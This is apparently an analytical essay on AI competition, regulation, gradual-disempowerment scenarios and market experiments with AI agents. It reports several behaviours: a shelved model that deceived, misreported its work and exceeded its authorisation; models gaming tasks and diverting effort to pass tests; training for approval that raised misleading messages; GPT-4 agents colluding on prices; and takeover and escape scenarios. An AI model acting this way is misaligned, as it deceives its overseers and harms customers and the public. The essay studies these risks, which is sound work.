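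Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that the shelved model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it also fell short on staying within its authorisation. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it would go beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

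These decisions show that competitive pressure doesn't always prevail, but they may have cost less than they appear to. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation left only a short gap. Siddiqui reports that in September the company had so little spare computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by delaying a new product.

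OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Huamani reports that senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Companies with so much money at stake probably do feel some pressure, though those that want an exemption from competition law also have an interest in saying so.

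Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable and others want training to stop. The companies have withheld the models from the public even though they could earn money from them, but they have also kept building models that many of their employees consider unsafe.

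### What customers can and can't demand

Customers give developers a reason to fix some kinds of dangerous behaviour. Customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions and then misreports its work, and these were among the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. A company that hires an AI accountant cares whether the accounts are accurate, and it can switch to a rival if they aren't. The lawyers suing the AI companies similarly argue that competition encourages responsibility and that private agreements would undermine it.

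This pressure is uneven, though. Gray Swan's testers found that some commercial models game their tasks far more often than others. Some buyers evidently care more about price or speed, or don't know that the models differ in this way.

Customers can also punish only the faults they see. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control would keep them satisfied until then. Customers also have no influence over a model that a company uses only for its own research. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but described an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. According to Axios, employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and Anthropic has pointed out that keeping models internal doesn't make them safe.

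### Bills and agreements

A law that binds every company removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. As of early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so its effect wouldn't depend on what a firm could pay after an accident. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties. On its own, that liability would still leave a $500 billion firm with too little incentive to avoid accidents that cost more than it could pay. But the act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months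 to start, which is a long time when OpenAI can replace a cancelled model within two months.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, is weaker. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but have set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The warnings could still be useful, since a company can learn from a rival's accident without slowing down. But a signatory that thinks a test would take too long can decide that the test isn't appropriate.

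OpenAI's own proposal, from the end of November, goes further in one respect, by requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models pass an agreed threshold of ability. Developers would measure ability partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has decided to publish how its own scores have changed. In the race model, publishing such scores would be dangerous, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risks. If the companies had a binding agreement, the scores would help them check for cheating. But according to its summary, OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

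### Races between states

Countries would still compete to develop AI if companies stopped competing. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it built nuclear and biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Huamani notes that the Trump administration wants American developers to outpace China's. One reader of Miller's essay predicted that if governments restricted AI as they restrict plutonium, development would speed up because it would move to government laboratories with better security and unlimited money.

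The race model can illustrate how replacing companies with national projects might affect safety. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 and two states with an enmity of 1 both give a product of 2, so with *μ* = 1 the chance of disaster is 50% in both cases. Merging the companies into national projects would make the race safer only if greater enmity between the states didn't offset the reduction in the number of teams.

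Markets probably speed up AI development. A company that automates a million jobs can keep much of the money it saves, while a government that did so would also have to deal with a million unemployed people. Rules within one country could also help. If several American companies are level with one another and the nearest Chinese developer is six months behind, none of the American companies can slow down to work on safety without falling behind the others. An enforceable rule that applied to all of them would give them up to six months for that work.

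For anything longer, governments would have to reach an agreement with their rivals. Nuclear weapons are a mixed precedent. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, partly because of treaties with inspections, but the United States and Russia each kept enough warheads to destroy the other. Governments keep plutonium out of private hands, and some of Miller's readers hoped governments could similarly control the most advanced AI chips. Another reader doubted it, because many other businesses need the chips and Chinese companies were already buying them through shell companies abroad.

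## What could happen when AI systems run the economy

Even if laws and treaties worked, and every AI system on sale did roughly what its owner told it to do, companies would still replace people with AI wherever this was cheaper. Some researchers think that markets might then stop serving people, without any AI system ever trying to seize power.

### Why markets have needed people

Markets serve people mainly because people have something to offer in return. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas help supply it because the customer can pay, and she can pay mostly because she works too. According to 2024 figures cited in the paper, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century.

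Governments also need people, because they tax workers' wages and rely on citizens to staff offices, courts and armies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helps explain why states built schools and extended political rights, since a modern economy needs educated workers and an army needs soldiers willing to fight. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

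People influence the economy and government deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, because whoever runs a factory or a country has to keep people alive and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Cotton planters needed enslaved people and treated them with great cruelty. Workers gained most from being needed when they could also quit, strike or vote. The worry about AI is that people could keep all these freedoms and still lose their bargaining power, because nobody would need their labor.

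### A company without people

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company seeks profit, but everyone involved wants that profit as a means to something else.

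Now suppose software replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers and an AI system replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits. An automated investment fund then buys the shares, and the company starts making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. In the simplest version of such an economy, one company buys mining robots and sells steel, while another buys steel and sells mining robots. The two could keep trading and expanding without any human customers.

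Alexander doubts that anyone would create such a loop on purpose. People founded the first companies to sell things to other people, and later companies sell to those companies, so every chain of sales should end with a human customer. Every chain of ownership should likewise end with a human shareholder.

It could still happen by accident if the chains became very long. Suppose each company provides 99% of what the next one in the chain really needs. After a hundred companies, only about 37% of what the final customers wanted would be left (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). This assumes the errors add up instead of cancelling out, and that customers never complain. Alexander's own example is a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could profit from tiny delays in signals. He wasn't sure whose needs this would serve.

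A closed loop could also start small and grow. Suppose automated companies without human owners hold 0.1% of the world's wealth and grow by 10% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3%. The loop would hold half of all wealth after about 105 years. If both grew at the same rate, its share would stay at 0.1%. So a small loop becomes dangerous only if it keeps growing faster than everyone else's wealth, which might happen if it reinvested all its income while people spent most of theirs on living expenses.

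Alexander called his essay speculative and didn't expect the future to look like this. He thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anybody had time to build an economy around it.

### Getting what people can measure

An economy could also fail people while appearing to serve them. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error can't help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because the results take years to appear and people will disagree about them.

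AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to crowd out goals that are hard to measure. A police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. The AI might prevent crimes at first, but later find that discouraging people from reporting them works better. Investors might ask AI advisers to spend their profits on improving the world, but the advisers might find it easier to just convince them that the world had improved.

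People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. Eventually, correcting the measures would become too complicated for them, so they would give that job to AI as well and judge its work by yet another measure. Because people really would be getting richer for a while, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

This could happen only if developers had at least partly failed to align their systems, and Christiano thought they would more likely succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the discussion under his essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that partial failure wouldn't last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control of everything else. Christiano agreed that the slow phase might last only about a year, but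 thought it would include people's last chance to change course.

### Companies that trade with each other

Andrew Critch (2021) describes a scenario called the "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software that can manage staff and finances spreads through every industry because companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin trading with one another until, as a group, they need nothing from outside. They pay their departing workers generously and sell people goods at very low prices.

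AI-run companies find human-run banks too slow, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with few records to audit. Lawyers struggle to argue that cheap goods have harmed anyone. People eventually agree that the companies are using up the farmland, water and air humans need, but by then they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them.

Critch also describes versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate to avoid falling behind. They end the same way because competition still rewards companies for removing slow human decisions. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It may be easier to redirect the whole group than to persuade one person to leave it. Similarly, making one company's AI safer may achieve little if its rivals then take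 its customers.

The companies' goal is the weakest part of the story. Critch describes it as roughly "maximizing production", but a company whose AI managers served its shareholders would make only what it could sell at a profit, and would pay out that profit when the shareholders asked for it. So either the managers learned the wrong goal in training, or the shareholders are too afraid of falling behind to take their money out. The first explanation fits Critch's description better, since he says the companies' true objectives are opaque and come from training.

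### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond companies. They point out that governments tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI, which gives companies another reason to automate. People who expect to lose their jobs may also stop training, which makes them easier to replace. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers might feel most secure shortly before the collapse.

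People could lose influence before any company was fully automated. *Gradual disempowerment* describes the later stages, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing it.

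Culture has depended on people too. A sect that forbids its members to grow food won't last long, which limits the harm its beliefs can do. AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs after the believers died. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of an idea that spreads easily through AI. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

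The state would also change. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to educate its citizens. If it replaced its soldiers with machines, it would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with countries that live on oil revenue, and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens. But those citizens can't vote out their rulers, which does fit the comparison. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so it seems such revenue doesn't always destroy political rights people already have.

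Governments can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence governments and the public. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Correcting one system can also weaken another. If a government gave everyone an income to make up for lost wages, people would depend on the government for food, and it would no longer depend on them for taxes. If it controlled what AI systems could publish, it might protect culture but would also gain power over what voters knew.

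David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours that many citizens might become full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay their group more would be the only way to get ahead. They would also have to counter the argument that the same resources could support millions of more sympathetic virtual beings.

### From one automated company to an economy nobody can redirect

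Consider a food company that belongs to the pension funds of a million people.

| Step | What happens | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company replaces its buyers and most of its managers with AI and cuts its costs by a tenth. | AI can do these jobs reliably, including the parts that nobody has written down. |
| 2 | Rivals do the same or go bankrupt. | No law requires human managers, and few customers will pay more to keep them. |
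| 3 | The board stops reviewing large decisions because rivals act within seconds. | Speed earns more than the board's corrections did. |
| 4 | The company leases its farmland to data centres, which pay more than growing food does. | Automated companies' spending grows much faster than people's. |
| 5 | Food prices rise and the savers object. The AI managers truthfully explain that a company that goes back to farming will lose money and its rivals will buy the land. | The owners of different companies can't agree to act together, and governments won't force them to. |
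| 6 | Years later the owners do agree, but nobody can carry out their decision. The same AI systems run the remaining farms, the ports and the power grid. | People have kept no working alternative, and the systems either disobey or can't change course without cutting off supplies. |

Christiano described something like the last step in his interview with AXRP. If people delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world, and they could prevent people from reversing the change.

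Each step is plausible, but all six have to happen. If each had an 80% chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 26% chance. At 50% each, the chance would be less than 2%. These figures are only illustrations, and the total risk could be higher because, as Critch's variations suggest, other sequences could lead to the same result. The most doubtful assumptions are that the owners would fail to agree while they still could, and that nobody would keep a way to run the farms without AI.

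### How this differs from a sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, an AI system might hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win. In the food company's case, no system needs a secret plan. Every step could be legal until the systems disobeyed an order, and the owners would approve most of the steps. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough.

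The market helps drive these changes. Competition forces the food company to automate, prices lead it to shift its land from wheat to data centres, and it loses business if its board holds back. The company could go through the early steps with AI systems far short of superintelligence, as long as they were cheaper than people and good enough at the work.

The two dangers can also combine. In the second part of his essay, Christiano describes AI systems that learn to seek influence because it helps them perform well in training. They might behave well until a war or a natural disaster left people unable to recover from a widespread failure. A country that had handed its farms and power stations to such systems would find it much harder to recover. This could also happen quickly. In Critch's fastest version, automated organisations build free houses for people and cover the Earth with factories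 in little more than a year after their first trades.

### Would owners still be in charge?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that they would all lose economic power. If AI systems don't earn wages either, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can make so many copies that wages fall to the cost of running a copy, and governments can tax whatever is left. Owners can tell their AI systems to invest for them, so competition doesn't force owners to give their property away. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group of people.

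This is a strong objection to the claim that everybody would lose control. But people who own almost nothing would still lose most of their influence long before the richest owners had reason to worry.

In the discussion under Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that ownership can become a formality. British officials collect taxes in the name of the king, who once had a real say in how to spend the money and now has almost none. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave up power partly because they remembered his execution. If owners lost control of AI in the same way, it would look more like an ordinary takeover.

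Kulveit also pointed out that shares are valuable only while a state enforces ownership. This is already true, but today a person who loses her savings can still look for a job. Owners can also lose influence without losing their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. A family could keep all its land and still become less important as factory owners grew richer.

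### Could loyal AI systems warn their owners?

If the food company's AI managers truly served the savers, they could warn the savers years before the land was gone and help them negotiate with the owners of rival companies. Davidson thinks the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could coordinate in this way. He guesses that everyone losing control even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

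Kulveit answered that it matters whom the AI serves. A system that served the American government as an institution might keep it running smoothly while officials approved whatever it proposed, whereas one that served the president personally could turn the republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the system's instructions.

Part of their disagreement is about the word "aligned". Systems that were starving people could hardly count as aligned in the broad sense, but Kulveit was using the narrow sense, in which a system only has to do what its developer wants. Such systems could follow every order and still leave people worse off, because each company might order something that no one would want all companies to do.

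Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. People might prefer AI systems that flatter them, and developers might stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings. Countries that distrusted each other might reject an agreement that would help them both. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought cultural change on that scale unlikely. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a century before their AI took over.

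### Richer but less in control

People could lose influence and still live better than they do now. Suppose the economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while people's share of spending falls from 90% to 20%. They would have 200 units to spend instead of 90. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet their basic needs.

Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment because the supply of some things, such as land, doesn't grow with the economy. With a 20% share, people could probably still buy enough farmland by spending more of their money on it. But suppose their share fell to 0.1% and automated companies spent 5% of their money on land. Even if people spent all their money on land, they could buy only about 2% of it. Whether this fed everyone would depend on how much food an acre could produce by then.

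Davidson questions whether handing over control would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might make better decisions for them. Patients let surgeons operate on them, but they can change surgeons, and people might not be able to change the systems that ran their economy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. By this standard, people could delegate many decisions without disaster, as long as they could take them back.

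### Would automated companies respect human property?

Competing AI companies would need a way to hold each other to their promises. Alexander thought the most hopeful outcome might be that they set up a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth, though he didn't want to guess whether it would protect people. It might, because a company that seized people's land could make its trading partners fear for their own.

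History gives less reason for confidence. European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from Indigenous peoples, and few concluded that this put their own farms in danger. People would be safer if they and the AI companies held the same kinds of property under the same laws, because it would then be harder to take one group's property without threatening the other's.

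Some legal scholars already want to give AI agents a place in company law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company for them and considers the objection that this would speed up disempowerment. Its answer is that governments could redistribute the gains from automation, especially to people who lose their jobs, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. This answer works only if voters still have enough power to obtain those remedies.

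### Will people resist in time?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops in which one loss of influence leads to another, but few that work in the opposite direction. People may also react in advance, just as customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. French drivers' protests stopped a rise in fuel tax within weeks. A government that let data centres replace farms would probably face much larger protests.

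Such resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička himself expects AI could bring major social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if only some countries held back, the countries whose people had lost the most influence might end up with the strongest economies.

People may have to act before the harm from AI is obvious, although Davidson thinks they can wait until the problem is clearer and then use better AI to help solve it. Striking workers have leverage only while the economy needs them, and soldiers can refuse orders only while armies still use human soldiers. For this reason, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

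Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and developing AI delegates that can speak for individual people. They regard direct limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

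## Models and experiments on AI agents in markets

Most scenarios for an automated economy focus on how competition displaces people, but competition also makes waste unprofitable. If a company's AI spends half its time on something the owners never asked for, the company produces less and loses money. Economists and computer scientists have begun to study whether competition restrains misaligned AI or makes its behaviour worse.

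### An AI agent with two aims

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the economist Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements models an economy in which every firm's owner gives an AI agent some computing capacity, *A*. In a software firm, the agent uses part of this to write the software that the firm sells. It diverts the rest, *b*, to something else, such as passing performance tests without solving the problem behind them. It chooses *b* to maximise

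*m*(*X*) × Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*).

Π(*A* − *b*) is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work. *f*(*b*) is the agent's score from the diverted work, which the owner doesn't value. The score rises with *b*, but more and more slowly. *X* is the total capacity that agents in the economy divert. A larger *X* raises the chance of a shared disaster, such as the failure of a computer system that many firms use, which would destroy part of everybody's output. *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep. If a disaster has a 10% chance and would destroy half of all output, *m* is 0.95.

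Pinter's agent values both its owner's profit and its score, whereas the robot in the theorem on incomplete goals ignored some of what people cared about. The owner knows this but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score. If the agent cares little enough about the score, it diverts nothing, so an agent with a misaligned goal can still do only useful work.

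### How falling wages restrain the agent

Suppose every agent in the economy halves its useful work. With the values Pinter uses in one example, each firm would then want 21% fewer engineers at the old wage. Because the number of engineers is fixed, the wage falls until firms are willing to hire them all again. The wage and output both fall by 13%. One more unit of useful AI work would now add 74% more to profit than before, so the agent loses more by diverting that unit.

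Only part of this restraint comes from wages, and that part comes at the engineers' expense. Even at the old wage, the value of another unit would have risen by 59%, because useful AI work had become scarce. None of this restraint would affect an agent that cared only about its score, because such an agent wouldn't mind losing profit.

In another of Pinter's examples, AI takes over more of people's work, and the share of tasks that need people falls from 65% to 55%. Wages then do less to restrain the agents, but useful AI work becomes more rewarding, and diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity. Output rises by about 5% while wages fall by about 11%. The agents serve their owners better but workers are worse off, which is close to what researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment expect.

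### Why there can be two outcomes

The threat of a disaster weakens the restraint because it makes profit less valuable to the agent, while the score counts as much as before. The agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster wipes out the firm's income next month. So each agent finds diversion more attractive the more the others divert.

This can lead to two very different outcomes in the same economy. Pinter gives an example in which a disaster destroys 99% of output:

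| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profit that firms expect to keep | 86% | 2% |
| Output before any disaster | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The agents divert little if they expect little diversion, because profit is then worth pursuing. If they expect a lot, profit is hardly worth pursuing and they divert a lot. A third solution, between these two at 35%, is unstable because a small error in the agents' expectations would grow.

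The example sets the weight that agents put on their score at 0.023. Above about 0.027, the low-diversion outcome disappears, so a slight worsening of alignment could suddenly increase diversion by a large amount. To reverse this, developers might have to align AI better than it was before the jump, because the high-diversion outcome remains possible at any weight above about 0.017. This is only a possibility, since the model doesn't describe how an economy moves from one outcome to the other.

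The feedback would disappear if a disaster reduced the agents' scores by the same proportion as it reduced profits. An AI system would therefore have a reason to prevent a disaster if it expected to lose its own computers in one, but not if it expected to survive.

The basic model also assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or the risk of disaster. Pinter relaxes this assumption by letting one system control the AI in many firms. Diversion then costs the controller less, because it also lowers the wages that its firms pay. But the controller recognises that diversion endangers all of its firms' income, which makes it more careful. Either effect can be larger. A single superintelligence running much of the economy would be more like this controller than like one of many small agents, so we can't tell from the model whether market prices would make it safer.

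### Whether companies buy too much AI

Owners also choose how much AI capacity to install. Each takes wages and the chance of disaster as given, but when all of them expand, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. The agents then divert more of the new capacity than any owner expected. This raises the risk for everybody, which encourages more diversion. In one example, owners install 1 unit of capacity although people would be best off with 0.86. Pinter proves that in an economy with one sector, a small coordinated cut raises welfare whenever agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk isn't too strong. If owners could prevent diversion, they would choose the right amount.

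A second sector can reverse this result. Suppose people want a product that combines software with a device. If device makers install more AI, they make more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The agents in software firms then have a reason to return to useful work. In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents 0.25%. Adding a unit of capacity to software firms raises total diversion by about 0.63 units, while adding one to device makers lowers it by about 0.02.

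The market therefore installs too little AI in the device sector. A small tax there would make people worse off, while a tax on AI capacity in software, or the same tax on both sectors, would make them better off. About 94% of the benefit from expanding the device sector comes from extra production and only a little from lower risk. Expansion reduces total diversion only if people need both goods and can't easily replace software with devices. To tax each sector correctly, a government would need to know how much that sector's agents divert, which nobody has measured.

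### Why more checking doesn't always help

Owners can pay for verification, for example with hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to score without doing the work. A firm that checks more gets more useful work from its agent. But when every firm does so, production expands, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the improvement. If there were no risk of a shared disaster, people would gain if firms all cut verification slightly together. With such a risk, each firm's checks also protect the others, so more verification could help or harm overall.

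Moving money from AI capacity to verification works better than adding tests to a growing stock of AI. The firms have less capacity but lose less of it to diversion, so useful output barely changes while the risk falls. Pinter shows that a small shift of this kind raises welfare, even where more verification alone would not.

All these results measure a disaster by the income people lose, and assume that people keep some income. The model can therefore represent a terrible recession but not extinction, which is the outcome that most worries people who fear superintelligence.

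### Asking AI models for the numbers

To see which outcome is more realistic, Pinter asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, three times each, about an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. The questions covered how much weight agents put on their scores, how likely a disaster would be if they diverted 10% of their capacity, and how much income people would keep after a disaster. The central answers imply that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the chance of a disaster would be between 0.1% and 1.3%. With these values, only one outcome is possible, and the shared risk hardly matters.

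This is weak evidence that AI agents are safe. The low rate of diversion came from the models' own answers, in most cases directly, and the calculation barely changed it. The twelve answers are also not independent, because they came from four models that learned from much of the same text. One of the four, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gamed its task in most of Gray Swan's test scenarios. Those tests didn't measure diverted capacity, but the result is a reason not to rely on the models' low estimates.

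The exercise is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The models also produced 36 scenarios, and two of the more pessimistic ones imply a 68% and an 83% chance of disaster. Pinter then combined values from within one model's ranges and again got several possible outcomes.

### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Experiments can measure how AI systems behave under commercial pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose the one they preferred and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second variant, the model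 also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles to find false or misleading claims.

The second variant gave these results:

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
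| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

A gain of 5 points means the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's 55% of the time. The largest increase in misleading messages was 188.6%, for Qwen on social media, from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. Most of the other increases were small. Success and dishonesty didn't always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without winning many more customers.

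The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misleading sales pitches still became more common, but false claims in campaign statements didn't change on average. GPT-4o-mini played both audiences, and it may reward a style of writing that people would dislike. To check, El and Zou showed 925 pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, so the persuasion worked on people too. But these people never bought anything. In one pitch, the model made up the claim that a watch case was silicone. A real customer could discover this, return the case and leave a bad review, but a misled voter can't undo a vote so easily.

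The experiment shows less about competition than its title suggests. In training, each model competed only against other versions of its own message, and a monopolist who wanted better advertising could train a model the same way. Competition matters because it gives companies a stronger reason to do this. More generally, the experiment shows that training a model for approval can make it less honest even when it is told to be truthful. That supports the pessimist's claim that developers train AI on scores that leave out things people value. However, both models are far weaker than the best ones of December 2026. A stronger model might not need to lie to persuade people, or it might lie in ways that GPT-4o would miss.

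### Language models that keep prices high

Competition can restrain AI agents only if they compete. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether they do, using two simulated firms, each with a GPT-4 agent setting its price for 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but the agents couldn't send each other messages. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. Each unit cost 1 to make. If each firm chose the most profitable price for a single round given the other's price, both would charge 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92.

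Fish and colleagues tried two instructions, with 21 runs for each, and the agents charged well above 1.47 under both. One instruction mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, and agents given it charged about 1.69. The other instead repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and it led to higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could write either instruction without expecting it to make any difference.

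High prices can last without an agreement if each firm fears retaliation. Suppose two shops each earn £50 a day. One could cut its prices and earn £80 today, but its rival would then do the same, and both would earn £30 a day from tomorrow. Over three days, the shop would make £140 by cutting its prices and £150 by leaving them alone.

Fish and colleagues found signs of this reasoning in the notes the agents wrote for themselves. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price was about 0.04 higher on average. A sentence recommending undercutting the competitor lowered the next price by about the same amount. These changes are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of a price war is probably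 not the only cause.

The problem has persisted with more capable models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the instruction that had led to higher prices, the average price was 1.79. Telling GPT-4 agents that early profit was better than late profit, which should weaken the threat of a future price war, didn't lower prices either. It led them to mention price wars more often in their notes.

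The agents were aligned in the narrow sense that they did what their owners wanted, but at customers' expense. Owners have little reason to correct an agent that earns them more money, and prosecutors may struggle to find an illegal agreement when the agents have never communicated. GPT-4 even told a user that it would not help sellers collude.

Collusion is easier between two firms with steady demand than in a real market, where a third firm could enter and charge less. When Fish and colleagues gave the two firms' agents different instructions, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival, although both prices stayed above the competitive level. Firms can also collude by dividing a market between them. In an experiment described in *Institutional AI* (2026), firms run by language models sold several products and came to specialise in different ones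 without communicating.

These experiments give a reason to doubt that rival AI systems would keep each other in check, because the agents found a way to cooperate at other people's expense without sending messages that anyone could intercept. But keeping prices high is easier than taking over a country together, because each firm can see the other's price and punish a small betrayal the next day. In a takeover, one betrayal could be final.

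### Markets where AI also does the buying

AI agents may eventually do much of the buying as well as the selling. El and Zou point out that tests with simulated customers would then be realistic, because the real customers would also be language models. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market of this kind. Agents acting for customers look for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, and other agents answer for the businesses. Researchers can use the simulation to measure how much customers gain and how easily a business can manipulate the customers' agents.

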